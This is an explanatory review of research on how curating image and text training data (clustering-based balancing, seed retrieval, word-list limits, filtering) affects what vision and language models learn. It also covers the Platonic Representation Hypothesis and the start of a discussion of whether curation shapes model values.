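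Web images have no labels to balance by, so curators can instead divide them into clusters and take equal numbers from each. The usual method, k-means, places k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each image to its nearest centre. This tends to split common things into several clusters and merge rare ones.

Suppose, adapting an example from Vo and colleagues, that an embedding is a single number. A pool has 6,000 images of dogs spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, two of gas stoves at 2 and two of clay stoves at 3. With three clusters, we would want centres at 1, 2 and 3. But k-means minimises the sum of squared distances between images and their nearest centres, and these centres give a sum of 20, all from the dogs. Centres at 0.95, 1.05 and 2.5 reduce the sum to 6, with 5 from the dogs and 1 from the stoves. If the curator then takes two images from each cluster, they get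 four dogs and two stoves, and both stoves may be gas.

The same thing happened in a real pool of 743 million images. Vo and colleagues divided it into 10,000 clusters with k-means, and about 300 of the clusters showed websites.

### Clustering the cluster centres

Their solution is to run k-means again on the centres of the first clusters, then on the centres of those, and so on. This works because centres are spread more evenly than the images. If p is the density of images in some region of an embedding space with d dimensions, the density of centres is approximately proportional to

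pᵗ, where t = d/(d + 2)

In two dimensions, t is 1/2. If images of dogs are 10,000 times as dense as images of stoves, the first set of centres is 100 times as dense around the dogs as around the stoves. Clustering those centres in a second round lowers the ratio to 10, a third round lowers it to about 3, and a fourth lowers it to less than 2.

In a space with many dimensions, t is close to 1 and each round evens out the density much less. Vo and colleagues therefore added extra rounds at the upper levels. They took the items closest to each centre, clustered just those, and repeated this ten times per level, which made 31 rounds in all. Their embeddings had 1,024 dimensions, so by the formula the dogs would still be about 5,800 times as dense after 31 rounds. In practice the clusters became much more even, so photographs presumably vary in far fewer ways than the embeddings have dimensions.

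The result is a tree. In one part of it, a large cluster of motorbikes contained smaller clusters that differed in background or viewing angle. To draw N images, the curator looks for the limit n that brings the total closest to N:

Σ min(n, sⱼ) ≈ N

Here sⱼ is the number of images in cluster j. Suppose the clusters contain 6,000 dogs, 900 gas stoves and 100 clay stoves, and the curator wants 1,500 images. The limit per cluster is 700, which gives 700 dogs, 700 gas stoves and all 100 clay stoves. Clay stoves rise from 1.4% to 6.7% of the data but remain rare, because the method never repeats an image. The curator then applies the same rule inside each cluster, so that the 700 dog images don't all show one breed.

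### Balanced and retrieved data from one pool

Vo and colleagues compared three datasets by training a model of DINOv2's largest size on each: 100 million images drawn this way, the raw pool, and 100 million images retrieved using only ImageNet-1k as the seed.

| Test | Raw pool | Retrieved | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, linear probe | 85.0 | 86.1 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-1k, nearest neighbours | 78.0 | 83.4 | 81.5 |
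| ObjectNet (everyday objects) | 67.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 80.6 |
| Paris landmarks | 75.6 | 65.7 | 79.5 |
| Oxford landmarks | 35.8 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| ADE20k | 50.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

Retrieval gave the best results on the benchmark that supplied its seeds, but the resulting model did worse than the one trained on uncurated data at recognizing everyday objects, landmarks and scenes. This is clearer evidence of the seeds' effect than the DINOv2 comparison, because the pool, the model and the size of the two curated datasets were the same.

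Balancing can also put common categories at a disadvantage by removing most of their images. Training on the raw pool again gave the best results on ADE20k, and Vo and colleagues found a likely reason. Nine of the 50 largest clusters showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings. They held more than 35 million images, 5% of the pool, but balancing kept only about 600,000 of them, or 0.6% of the new dataset. A model meant for indoor scenes might therefore do better with the unbalanced data.

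The landmark results are less consistent. Balancing more than doubled the smaller model's Oxford score, from 14.3 to 32.1, but slightly lowered the larger model's. The gains also depend on how the clustering is done. On iNaturalist, balancing raised the smaller model's accuracy from 65.9% to 75.7% when the researchers used a method that spreads out the starting points for k-means, but only to 69.0% when they started from random images.

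Balancing also helped with text. Vo and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models on lightly filtered Common Crawl pages and on a balanced selection of them. Accuracy on a hard set of school science questions rose from 35.5% to 40.1%, and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 19.1% to 22.5%. When the pages had already passed a filter that favours text like Wikipedia, the gains fell to 3.2 points and half a point.

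### Balancing with a word list

Curators can use captions to balance images without embeddings. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the method OpenAI had briefly described for CLIP's training data and called their version MetaCLIP. It uses a list of 500,000 entries, made up of all 86,654 WordNet synsets plus words, word pairs and article titles from the English Wikipedia.

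The program searches each caption for entries from the list and drops captions that contain none. This removed about half of the English captions and left 1.6 billion image-caption pairs. About 114,000 entries never appeared, while 16,000, or 3.2% of the list, accounted for 94.5% of all matches. The entry "photo" alone matched 54 million times.

MetaCLIP then limits each entry to about 20,000 pairs. An entry that matches c captions selects each of them with probability

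p = min(1, 20,000/c)

The program keeps a pair if at least one of its entries selects it. A pair whose caption contains only the entry "photo" has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept. If the caption also contains an entry with fewer than 20,000 matches, the pair is always kept. The method therefore favours captions that mention something rare, as long as it is on the list.

Xu and colleagues trained CLIP models for the same number of steps on the full 1.6 billion image-text pairs and on the 400 million that remained after balancing. Balancing raised accuracy on ImageNet from 61.9% to 65.5% and the average across 26 tests from 56.6% to 58.2%. Among individual tests, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 63.4% on bird species and from 19.9% to 26.8% on aircraft types, but fell from 77.0% to 70.7% on car models and from 58.2% to 41.5% on handwritten digits. The entries "1" and "2" were among the 20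 most common in the pool, so the limit on pairs per entry may have removed many pictures of numerals.

The limit also affects which categories benefit from more data. Xu and colleagues built two datasets from a larger pool, one of a billion pairs with the limit at 20,000 and one of 2.5 billion with the limit at 170,000. Models trained on the two datasets had almost the same average scores. In a larger CLIP model, the 20,000 limit gave better results for birds (83.1% against 80.1%) and aircraft (48.9% against 44.6%), while the 170,000 limit gave better results for cars (88.7% against 86.5%).

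*Concept Aware Batch Sampling* (2026), a more recent method for controlling which concepts appear in each training batch, still uses WordNet synsets to find synonyms and merge them into one concept.

### DINOv3's mixture

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues combined balancing and retrieval. They embedded their 17 billion Instagram images with DINOv2 and built a five-level tree of clusters, with 200 million at the bottom and 25,000 at the top. Balanced sampling from this tree gave 1.689 billion images. They added a second part, retrieved using seed datasets, and a third part of existing research datasets, including ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-22k and Mapillary's street scenes.

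Before the main training run, they compared the ingredients in shorter runs.

| Data | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixture | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

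Balancing worked better for everyday objects and landmarks, retrieval worked better for ImageNet and species, and the mixture beat both on every test. Unlike in Vo and colleagues' experiment, retrieval didn't hurt performance on landmarks, probably because the seeds were more varied than ImageNet-1k alone.

The training mixture gives ImageNet-1k much more weight than its size would suggest. In 10% of training steps, the batch contained only ImageNet-1k images. The other batches mixed images from everything else. With 4,096 images per batch and a million steps in total, the ImageNet-1k batches contained about 410 million images. The dataset has only 1.28 million, so the model trained on each one around 320 times. Even if all the other batches had contained only balanced Instagram images, the model would have trained on each of those about twice. It therefore trained on a photograph that someone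 had chosen to illustrate one of the thousand ImageNet classes roughly 150 times as often as on a typical Instagram photograph.

Siméoni and colleagues reserved these batches for ImageNet-1k because earlier research had found that a small set of very good data works best in separate batches. They didn't report a run without these batches, so the effect on DINOv3's categories is unknown.

### When balanced data isn't enough

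A balanced dataset doesn't guarantee balanced training. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues, 2025) applied the tree method to 350 million small squares cut from scans of healthy and cancerous tissue. The team kept a balanced 10% and trained DINOv2-style models on the full and the reduced data for the same number of steps.

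With ordinary random batches, balancing did not help. Average accuracy on eight tests of small tissue regions was 79.8% with the balanced data and 79.9% with all the data. On nine tests of whole scans, balancing lowered the area under the curve (where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) from 82.6 to 81.5.

The reason seems to be a conflict between balance and size. Two large groups of images made up about two-thirds of the pool, and the smallest clusters soon ran out of images. Any selection larger than about 1% of the data was therefore still substantially unbalanced, like the earlier example of 1,500 images with only 100 clay stoves. A smaller selection would be more balanced but less varied.

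Chen and colleagues instead changed the batches so that each drew equally from all the top-level clusters, which meant repeating images from the small clusters more often. The scores rose to 82.0% and 83.3. They didn't try the same batching method with the full dataset, so it isn't clear that the balanced selection contributed anything beyond the clusters.

The researchers also balanced the images by 266 classes based on tissue type and diagnosis, using the same kind of batches. This gave 80.8% and 82.8, slightly below the automatic clusters. The clusters corresponded only weakly to features that pathologists' software measures, such as the shape and colour of cells. Automatic groupings can evidently help training even when they don't match the distinctions specialists would draw.

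### Homes in Africa and Europe

Retrieval and balancing might also affect whose version of an object a model recognises. Oquab and colleagues tested DINOv2 on Dollar Street, using photographs of 94 kinds of household item from 289 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was 74.0% for homes in Africa and 89.7% for homes in Europe, and it rose from 67.4% in the lowest income group to 90.5% in the highest. The drops given in the paper's text, 25.7% for Africa and 31.7% for poorer homes, don't match its table, where the differences are 15.7 and 23.1 percentage points.

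The researchers ran that test only on the finished model, so it doesn't link the gap to curation. Vo and colleagues did compare datasets.

| Homes | Raw pool | Retrieved | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 72.3 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| Europe | 89.8 | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| Lowest incomes | 65.4 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| Highest incomes | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.7 |

The gap between Africa and Europe was 17.5 points with raw data, 18.2 with retrieval and 16.3 with balancing. Retrieval widened the gap and balancing narrowed it, each by about a point, which could be noise. Vo and colleagues think the limits of their raw image pool may explain the gap, and that curating a much larger and more varied pool could make the model fairer. If the crawl has no images of clay stoves from African kitchens, for example, curation can't add them.

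DINOv3's pool was more than 20 times as large. According to a copy of its model card on Hugging Face, DINOv3 performs better across regions than DINOv2, but its results still differ between Europe and Africa and drop notably for the poorest homes.

### What self-supervised models owe to human labels

Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* advertises image representations "trained without human supervision". Siméoni and colleagues go further and describe self-supervised features as not biased toward any specific supervision or task. The first claim fairly describes the training task, which doesn't require the model to predict labels. The second is hard to reconcile with how the training data was assembled.

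People sorted photographs into WordNet's classes to make ImageNet. Oquab and colleagues then used an image model trained on ImageNet-22k to select most of DINOv2's training data by similarity to ImageNet. They also used ImageNet's labels to tune DINOv2's training recipe, by measuring its nearest-neighbour accuracy. DINOv3's Instagram images were clustered using similarities computed with DINOv2, and a tenth of DINOv3's training batches used ImageNet-1k directly.

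*Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025), a study of ocean recordings, argues that DINOv2's curation, which its makers call self-supervised, still needs a large labelled dataset for matching. Retrieval uses only the photographs in this seed dataset, not their labels, and would work equally well if they were unlabelled. But almost all the seeds were research datasets that people had assembled around a list of categories.

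An experiment by Vo and colleagues suggests that balancing doesn't remove this dependence, although it was meant to. They originally clustered images using embeddings from a model trained on ImageNet-1k. When they used a model trained on the raw pool instead, the balanced data gave worse results than uncurated data on six of seven tests. Accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 was 63.0%, compared with 65.9% for raw data and 75.7% for the original method. The embeddings of a model trained on unbalanced images probably capture similarities between rare things poorly, so the clusters don't separate them. Vo and colleagues list the reliance on ImageNet as a limitation. It may not apply everywhere, because they successfully balanced satellite images using embeddings from a model trained on the raw images.

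Several results limit how much this inheritance can explain. The model trained on the balanced data reached 75.7% on iNaturalist 2018, compared with 64.1% for the model that supplied the embeddings, so it wasn't limited to the older model's abilities. Removing the thousand ImageNet-1k classes from ImageNet-22k lowered DINOv2's accuracy on those classes by only 0.6 points. A model trained on random web images still reached 83.3% on ImageNet-1k, so it could usually tell the classes apart even though no one had selected its pretraining images to illustrate them.

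That last figure comes from a linear probe, so it measures readability. Retrieval improved nearness more. In Vo and colleagues' comparison, retrieval with ImageNet-1k raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet by 5.4 points over the raw pool, but linear-probe accuracy by only 1.1. In DINOv3's comparison, retrieval raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by 3.9 points and linear-probe accuracy by 1.9. Human selection seems to have a modest effect on whether the model can tell ImageNet's classes apart and a larger one on whether it groups images by them.

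The label "uncurated" can be misleading. Fan and colleagues trained caption-free models on MetaCLIP's images, which a program had chosen by matching their captions against WordNet and Wikipedia. Siméoni and colleagues still describe this work as scaling without data curation.

Nobody in this field has yet tested the effect of changing the seed dataset's category scheme. A direct test would retrieve two datasets from the same pool, one seeded with ImageNet and the other with a collection of the same size organised differently, such as a household goods shop's catalogue, and train a model on each. If the second model grouped stoves by fuel and did not separate dog breeds, the difference would come from the seeds. If both models distinguished whippets from Italian greyhounds equally well, the explanation would have to be the pool or the images themselves.

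## Whether large models reach the same categories from different data

Most of the curation effects described so far were observed in models that are small by current standards. If larger models end up with the same categories whatever their training data, curation would affect how quickly a model learns to tell whippets from Italian greyhounds, but not whether it learns to.

### The convergence hypothesis

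*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for this view. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives on different data, and even on different media such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly represent the reality that produced them.

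Two models' embeddings can't be compared number by number, because the seventh number in one model has nothing to do with the seventh in the other. Huh and colleagues compare neighbourhoods instead. For each item i in a collection, they find the k nearest items according to model A and according to model B, and calculate the overlap:

agreement(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours, and the final score is the average over all items. The comparison between an image model and a language model uses captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The image model embeds the pictures and the language model embeds the captions. If four of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a whippet have captions among the ten nearest to the whippet's caption, the agreement for that item is 0.4.

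Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models in this way. Models that performed well on many tasks agreed with one another more than weak models did. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with image models. But the highest agreement between a language model and an image model trained without captions was only about 0.16, meaning that they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

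### Why larger models might agree

They give three reasons to expect convergence, and all of them depend on the training data more than they seem to.

One reason to expect large models to reach the same categories is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. Almost any embedding that separates dogs from stoves will work if that is the only task, but fewer will work if the model must also name breeds and judge distances. Each training example adds a similar constraint, so models trained on more data should have fewer ways to differ. However, if the training data contains no electric stoves, it doesn't rule out an embedding that fails to distinguish them from other stoves.

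Greater capacity is another reason large models may reach the same categories. If one representation is best for a training objective, larger models are more likely to get close to it, while smaller models learn different approximations. But the best representation also depends on the training data, so it can differ between two curated datasets.

The last reason is that networks tend to find simple fits, even though a large model could fit the same data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues argue that this bias towards simplicity grows with model size. If a dataset has very few electric stoves, the simplest fit may well ignore how a stove is heated.

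They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world made of separate events. Every photograph or sentence records one event completely, and no two events produce the same record. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. With enough data and capacity, its embeddings satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where f(a) is the embedding of observation a, c is a constant, and PMI is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations. An image model and a language model would arrive at the same similarities, because both kinds of record preserve how often events occur together.

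The same formula shows how curation could change the result. Suppose a pool has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show whippets, 100 show racetracks and 50 show both. Whippets and racetracks then appear together five times as often as chance would predict. If a filter removes the 50 photographs that show whippets without a racetrack, the ratio rises to 9.5. A perfect learner trained on the filtered pool would place whippets closer to racetracks than one trained on the full pool, and more data from the same filter wouldn't correct the error.

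Huh and colleagues accept something close to this. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but to reflect those biases more accurately. They also predict that scale will reduce false statements if the training data is sufficiently diverse.

### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

Some of the measured convergence is an artifact of how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can appear more alike even when their representations are unrelated. For measures that compare all the embeddings at once, the score expected by chance grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of test items. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.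 For two models with 24 and 32 layers, the reported score is the highest of 768.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between the two models' items many times, repeating the search for the best layers and recalculating the score each time. They then counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards global agreement largely disappeared, but image and language models still shared neighbours to a significant degree.

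Whether those shared neighbours reflect shared categories depends on how many pictures the collection contains. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so the nearest neighbour of a gas stove might be a refrigerator because the collection has no other stove. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures. The agreement between DINOv2 and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection (150,000 pictures at the largest size), agreement remained stable. The two models evidently agree on roughly what kind of thing a picture shows, but not on which pictures are most alike.

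Models of the same medium agreed much more closely. Pairs such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, or two sizes of one language model, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. DINOv2 and CLIP were trained on images chosen in different ways, so their agreement is some of the better evidence that image models can reach similar neighbourhoods from different data.

Koepke and colleagues also compared the distances between all pairs of images in ImageNet with the distances between long, detailed captions for them. The rank correlation between these distances was only 51% to 58% of the level that image models reach with each other. Within single ImageNet classes, it reached 77% to 85% of that level. They conclude that images and text share broad categories but organise the details differently. The figures within classes don't fit this conclusion neatly, because agreement on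 the general layout of the classes fell short by a similar amount (0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models). The test with 15 million pictures is still the clearest evidence of disagreement over details.

It is also unclear whether agreement between image and language models is still increasing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among the newer ones, agreement no longer rose with ability as measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative, though image and language models still agree with each other much less than models of the same medium do.

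Untrained models can look similar on some measures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, on a measure that compares all the embeddings at once. Part of the similarity between trained models on this measure must therefore come from their shared design. But *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained models.

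A high score also doesn't show what the models have in common. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem, a philosophical puzzle about what determines the content of a representation. If every whippet in a test collection stands on a racetrack, one model could group the photographs by dog and another by track, and each photograph would have the same neighbours in both models.

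### Image models trained on different datasets

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave 162 image models the same 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object to find out which groupings the models share. They broke down each model's similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions, each with high values for some group of photographs. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

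People judged that 80% of the most widely shared dimensions grouped photographs at least partly by concept, such as animals or food, but they could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared ones. Even so, no dimension scored above 0.54 for how well it matched across models, while repeating the analysis on a single model typically gives about 0.84. The less shared dimensions also contributed just as much to the similarities between photographs in a model, so a large part of what each model represents is particular to it.

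Changing the dataset had little effect on how widely a model's dimensions were shared with other models. Mahner and colleagues found no difference in sharing between models trained on ImageNet's thousand-class subset and models trained on the much larger full ImageNet collection. Average sharing scores also varied less among seven CLIP models with the same design but different web datasets than among seven models drawn at random from all 162 in the study.

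This second comparison doesn't show that the seven datasets produced the same categories. Models drawn at random also differ in architecture and objective, so their scores should vary more. Two models can also have the same average score even if one lacks a dimension for stoves and the other lacks one for dogs. Data had a clearer effect in a comparison with a much narrower dataset. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models of the same design trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106.

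The seven datasets also came from the web and probably overlap a good deal. *Displacement Geometry* acknowledges that current foundation models cannot be completely independent, since most use sources such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Two models may agree because both recovered something about the world or because both trained on the same pages.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small models on datasets of equal size and varied how many examples the two datasets shared, from none to all. In nearly all their experiments, the more examples the datasets shared, the more similar the models' representations were. They also varied how many image classes the datasets had in common, which is closer to what a filter does when it removes a subject, and saw the same trend in most of their tests.

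*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes language models that were each trained on text in only one language, with no shared documents. A mapping could still align their representations of sentences with the same meaning. The match was better with larger models, more data and more closely related languages. The models must have learned something common to the languages, or to the world their speakers describe. The better match between closely related languages suggests that the training text still matters.

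### Training on the unfiltered web

If large models reach the same categories from different data, filtering should become unnecessary with enough computation. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this on language models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and compared training on a whole sample with training on what remained after filtering. For the smallest sample, they tried five filters.

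| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM | The RefinedWeb pages left after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

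The researchers trained each model for many different lengths of time, often with many passes over the same data, and looked for the lowest loss it could reach. The smallest model showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered sample than on the datasets from the four less strict filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered datasets. Filtered data gave better results early in training, but large models soon had little left to learn from it.

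Larger samples needed disproportionately more training to overtake the RefinedWeb filter. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the sample of 670 million tokens, three over the sample of 2 billion and ten over the sample of 10 billion. The number of passes fell rapidly as model size increased, and a model with 80 million parameters didn't seem able to overtake the filter at all on the largest sample.

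The researchers used these trends to estimate how much training compute the full 240-trillion-token pool would need to overtake its RefinedWeb version. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assumed four passes over the data. Both came to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the paper's figure for the largest known pretraining runs. They calculate operations as six times parameters times training tokens, so with four passes over the pool, 10³⁰ operations would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters. These estimates extrapolate very far, because the largest sample in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the full pool.

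### What large models learn from junk

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto also added two kinds of text to the 670-million-token sample: random strings of invented words, and additional web pages with their words shuffled. The performance gap between models trained with and without the random strings narrowed as the models grew. The smallest model did worse with the shuffled pages, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them, even when there were several times as many shuffled pages as normal ones.

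A model can still learn from a shuffled page which words belong together. "The capital of France is Paris" contains "France" and "Paris" in any order, and this kind of co-occurrence also best predicted linear representations of facts. A large model presumably learns to detect shuffled text and keep the disorder out of its predictions for normal text. It can't do this at the first word of a page, where no earlier text indicates whether the page is shuffled, and the advantage disappeared there.

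The researchers illustrate this with a simple linear model that has r components and has to learn several unrelated tasks. Its smallest possible error, apart from random noise, is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where the σ's measure the strength of the patterns to be learned, from strongest to weakest. With enough components, this sum is zero, and useless tasks do no harm. If there are too few, the model loses the weakest patterns. In the simplest case, a task's σ² is proportional to its frequency, so the rare tasks go first. A small model trained on the whole web might therefore lose a rare category that it would have kept with a well-chosen filter, while a large enough model would keep it either way.

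The researchers expect that a model would learn a false statement, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France, if it trained on enough pages that said so. In a small check of four academic subjects, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting correct answers as contradicting them.

This study measured the models' loss, not the categories they use. Its three test sets were the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts, so a model could reach a lower loss without representing a dialect or a kind of stove any better. The study also doesn't show that all the datasets lead to the same model. The unfiltered sample did better because the filters removed pages containing something useful that the remaining pages lacked.

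The unfiltered pool is also unrepresentative of the world, so training without filters would preserve any imbalance already in the crawl, such as its shortage of African American Language.

### Everyday, satellite and cell images

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, changed the data more drastically while keeping the model design the same. They trained three identical DINOv3 models with 300 million parameters, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells, using 10 million images for each. The everyday photographs were a random sample of DINOv3's own training data, which had already gone through balancing and retrieval.

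The researchers then compared the models with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. They used functional MRI, which shows where activity occurs, and magnetoencephalography, which shows when. For their main measure, the encoding score, they fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from a model's embeddings, then correlated its predictions with the activity recorded for new images. They also checked whether successive layers of the model matched successive brain regions (the spatial score) and successive moments in the brain's response (the temporal score).

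Training on each kind of image improved the models' encoding, spatial and temporal scores, but the model trained on everyday photographs ended with significantly higher scores on all three than the satellite and cell models (p < 0.001). The satellite and cell models partly matched early visual areas, which respond to simple features such as edges, but the everyday model matched those areas better.

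Among models trained on the full DINOv3 dataset, the average encoding score rose only from 0.096 to 0.107 as the models grew from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. These averages cover the whole brain, including regions that have little to do with vision. The largest model reached a correlation of 0.45 in the best-predicted spot.

A high encoding score means a linear formula can extract information related to brain activity from the embeddings. The score doesn't show what that information is or whether the model groups photographs by category, so a model could match the brain fairly well and still treat gas and electric stoves as the same thing. The test also favoured the everyday model, because the people in the scanner were looking at everyday scenes and objects. The ranking might have been different if they had viewed cell images.

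Some indirect evidence connects brain similarity with shared categories. In Mahner and colleagues' study, models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting both activity in a macaque's visual cortex (r = 0.74) and people's judgements of which objects are alike (r = 0.76). But these correlations are across very different models, and images of cells differ from images of kitchens much more than two filtered versions of one web crawl differ from each other.

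### The training objective as a cause

The training objective can change what a model represents even when the data stay the same. Li and colleagues trained models on identical images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit. Models trained to name the same attributes had more similar representations than a pair in which one named only shapes and the other only digits. Mahner and colleagues compared models trained on the same indoor scenes and found that those trained to recognise objects had the most widely shared dimensions, while those trained to remove noise from images had the least widely shared.

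*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides a test at larger scale. It describes LingBot-Vision, an image model that combines DINO's self-supervised task with a task about boundaries. During training, the researchers hide the parts of an image where the model itself predicts an edge. The model must then reconstruct the edge's position and direction as well as the usual content.

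In a preliminary experiment, they trained models on the same ImageNet photographs with and without the boundary task. Adding the task made distances easier to read from the embeddings but left the object categories almost unchanged. The share of accurate depth estimates in indoor scenes rose from 81.4% to 84.4%, while nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet classes rose only from 81.6% to 81.8%. Hiding the edges without training the models to predict their geometry didn't help.

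They then trained a larger model on 161 million images and compared it with the largest DINOv3 model. In the first two rows, lower numbers are better.

| Test | LingBot-Vision | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth error, indoor scenes | 0.296 | 0.309 |
| Depth error, driving scenes | 2.552 | 2.346 |
| Labelling pixels, ADE20K | 53.5 | 55.9 |
| Labelling pixels, VOC | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 86.3 | 87.9 |
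| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 83.4 | 85.7 |

LingBot-Vision has about a seventh as many parameters as DINOv3 and a dataset less than a tenth as large. Fu and colleagues also skipped the elaborate clustering that balanced DINOv3's images. They credit the training objective for the model's strong results on depth and pixel labelling, which are called dense tasks because they require a prediction for every part of an image. The preliminary experiment supports this explanation for depth.

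The comparison is weaker evidence on whether the choice of images matters. About 143 million of LingBot-Vision's 161 million images were retrieved using DINOv2 embeddings and seed datasets that included ImageNet. Another seed was NYU-Depth v2, the source of the indoor depth test on which LingBot-Vision did best. Its dataset was smaller and simpler than DINOv3's, but the images were selected in much the same way. LingBot-Vision trailed DINOv3 and did slightly worse than DINOv2 on ImageNet's object classes.

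A training objective can make a model focus on shapes, distances or names, but only for things in the data. If every stove in a dataset burns gas, training the model to detect object boundaries may help it represent a stove's outline without giving it a category for electric stoves.

### Robust and sensitive categories

Broad categories of common things seem robust to changes in training data. Dogs, food and vehicles appear in almost any large collection of everyday images and look different from one another, and the dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found in many models group photographs into categories like these. ImageNet's classes also seem fairly robust, since a linear probe could separate them almost as well when the model was trained on random web images as when it was trained on curated ones.

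Models can learn some categories even when examples of them are removed from the training data, because other data imply them. Language models learned an unusual grammatical pattern from related ones, and models trained without medical text could still tell medical from non-medical words. In such cases, it is plausible that models trained on different data reach the same category, since different datasets can supply different clues to it.

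Finer and rarer distinctions seem sensitive to the choice of training data. In the controlled comparisons, this choice strongly affected how well models told species apart, recognised the country where a photograph was taken and read charts. Accuracy on specialised facts, such as those about diseases or viruses, also depends heavily on the data.

The effects of retrieval on ImageNet's classes suggest that pretraining data changes how a model groups things more than it changes what a probe can read from the model. A study that uses only probes could therefore find that two models have the same categories even though one groups photographs by breed and the other by background.

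Larger models learn rarer things from the same data, so scale may move some categories from the sensitive group to the robust one. It can't help models learn what is neither in the data nor inferable from it, and in the medical and viral experiments the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. Social categories are harder to assign to either group. The image studies of convergence tested mostly objects and scenes, for which there is often a correct answer about what is in a picture. When people disagree about how to group one another, different collections of text may support different groupings, and there may be no single answer for models to converge on.

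## Whether curation shapes values

Social categories matter partly because people apply values through them. Someone who opposes harming people, for example, has to decide who counts as a person and what counts as harm. If language models also apply their values through categories, and curation shapes those categories, then curation shapes the models' values.

"Values" here means the considerations that influence a model's answer when a question has no single right answer. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) uses roughly this definition.

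### From categories to values

The argument works in a weak sense. Suppose an assistant always puts safety before cost but can't tell gas stoves from electric ones. It will either warn every stove owner about gas leaks or warn nobody. A model with the same priorities that can tell the stoves apart will behave differently.

The claim that curation changes a model's priorities as well as its categories is stronger and needs separate evidence. It doesn't follow from the argument about categories, because two people can agree on what counts as an animal and still disagree about how much animals matter.

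Pretrained models seem to have moral categories. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found five, including care, loyalty and authority, in models' representations before post-training. Post-training made care easier to separate in a Llama model and sanctity easier to separate in a Mistral model, but it made all five harder to separate in a Qwen model. These results measure how easily they can be read from a model's representations, so they don't show that the model acts on the categories.

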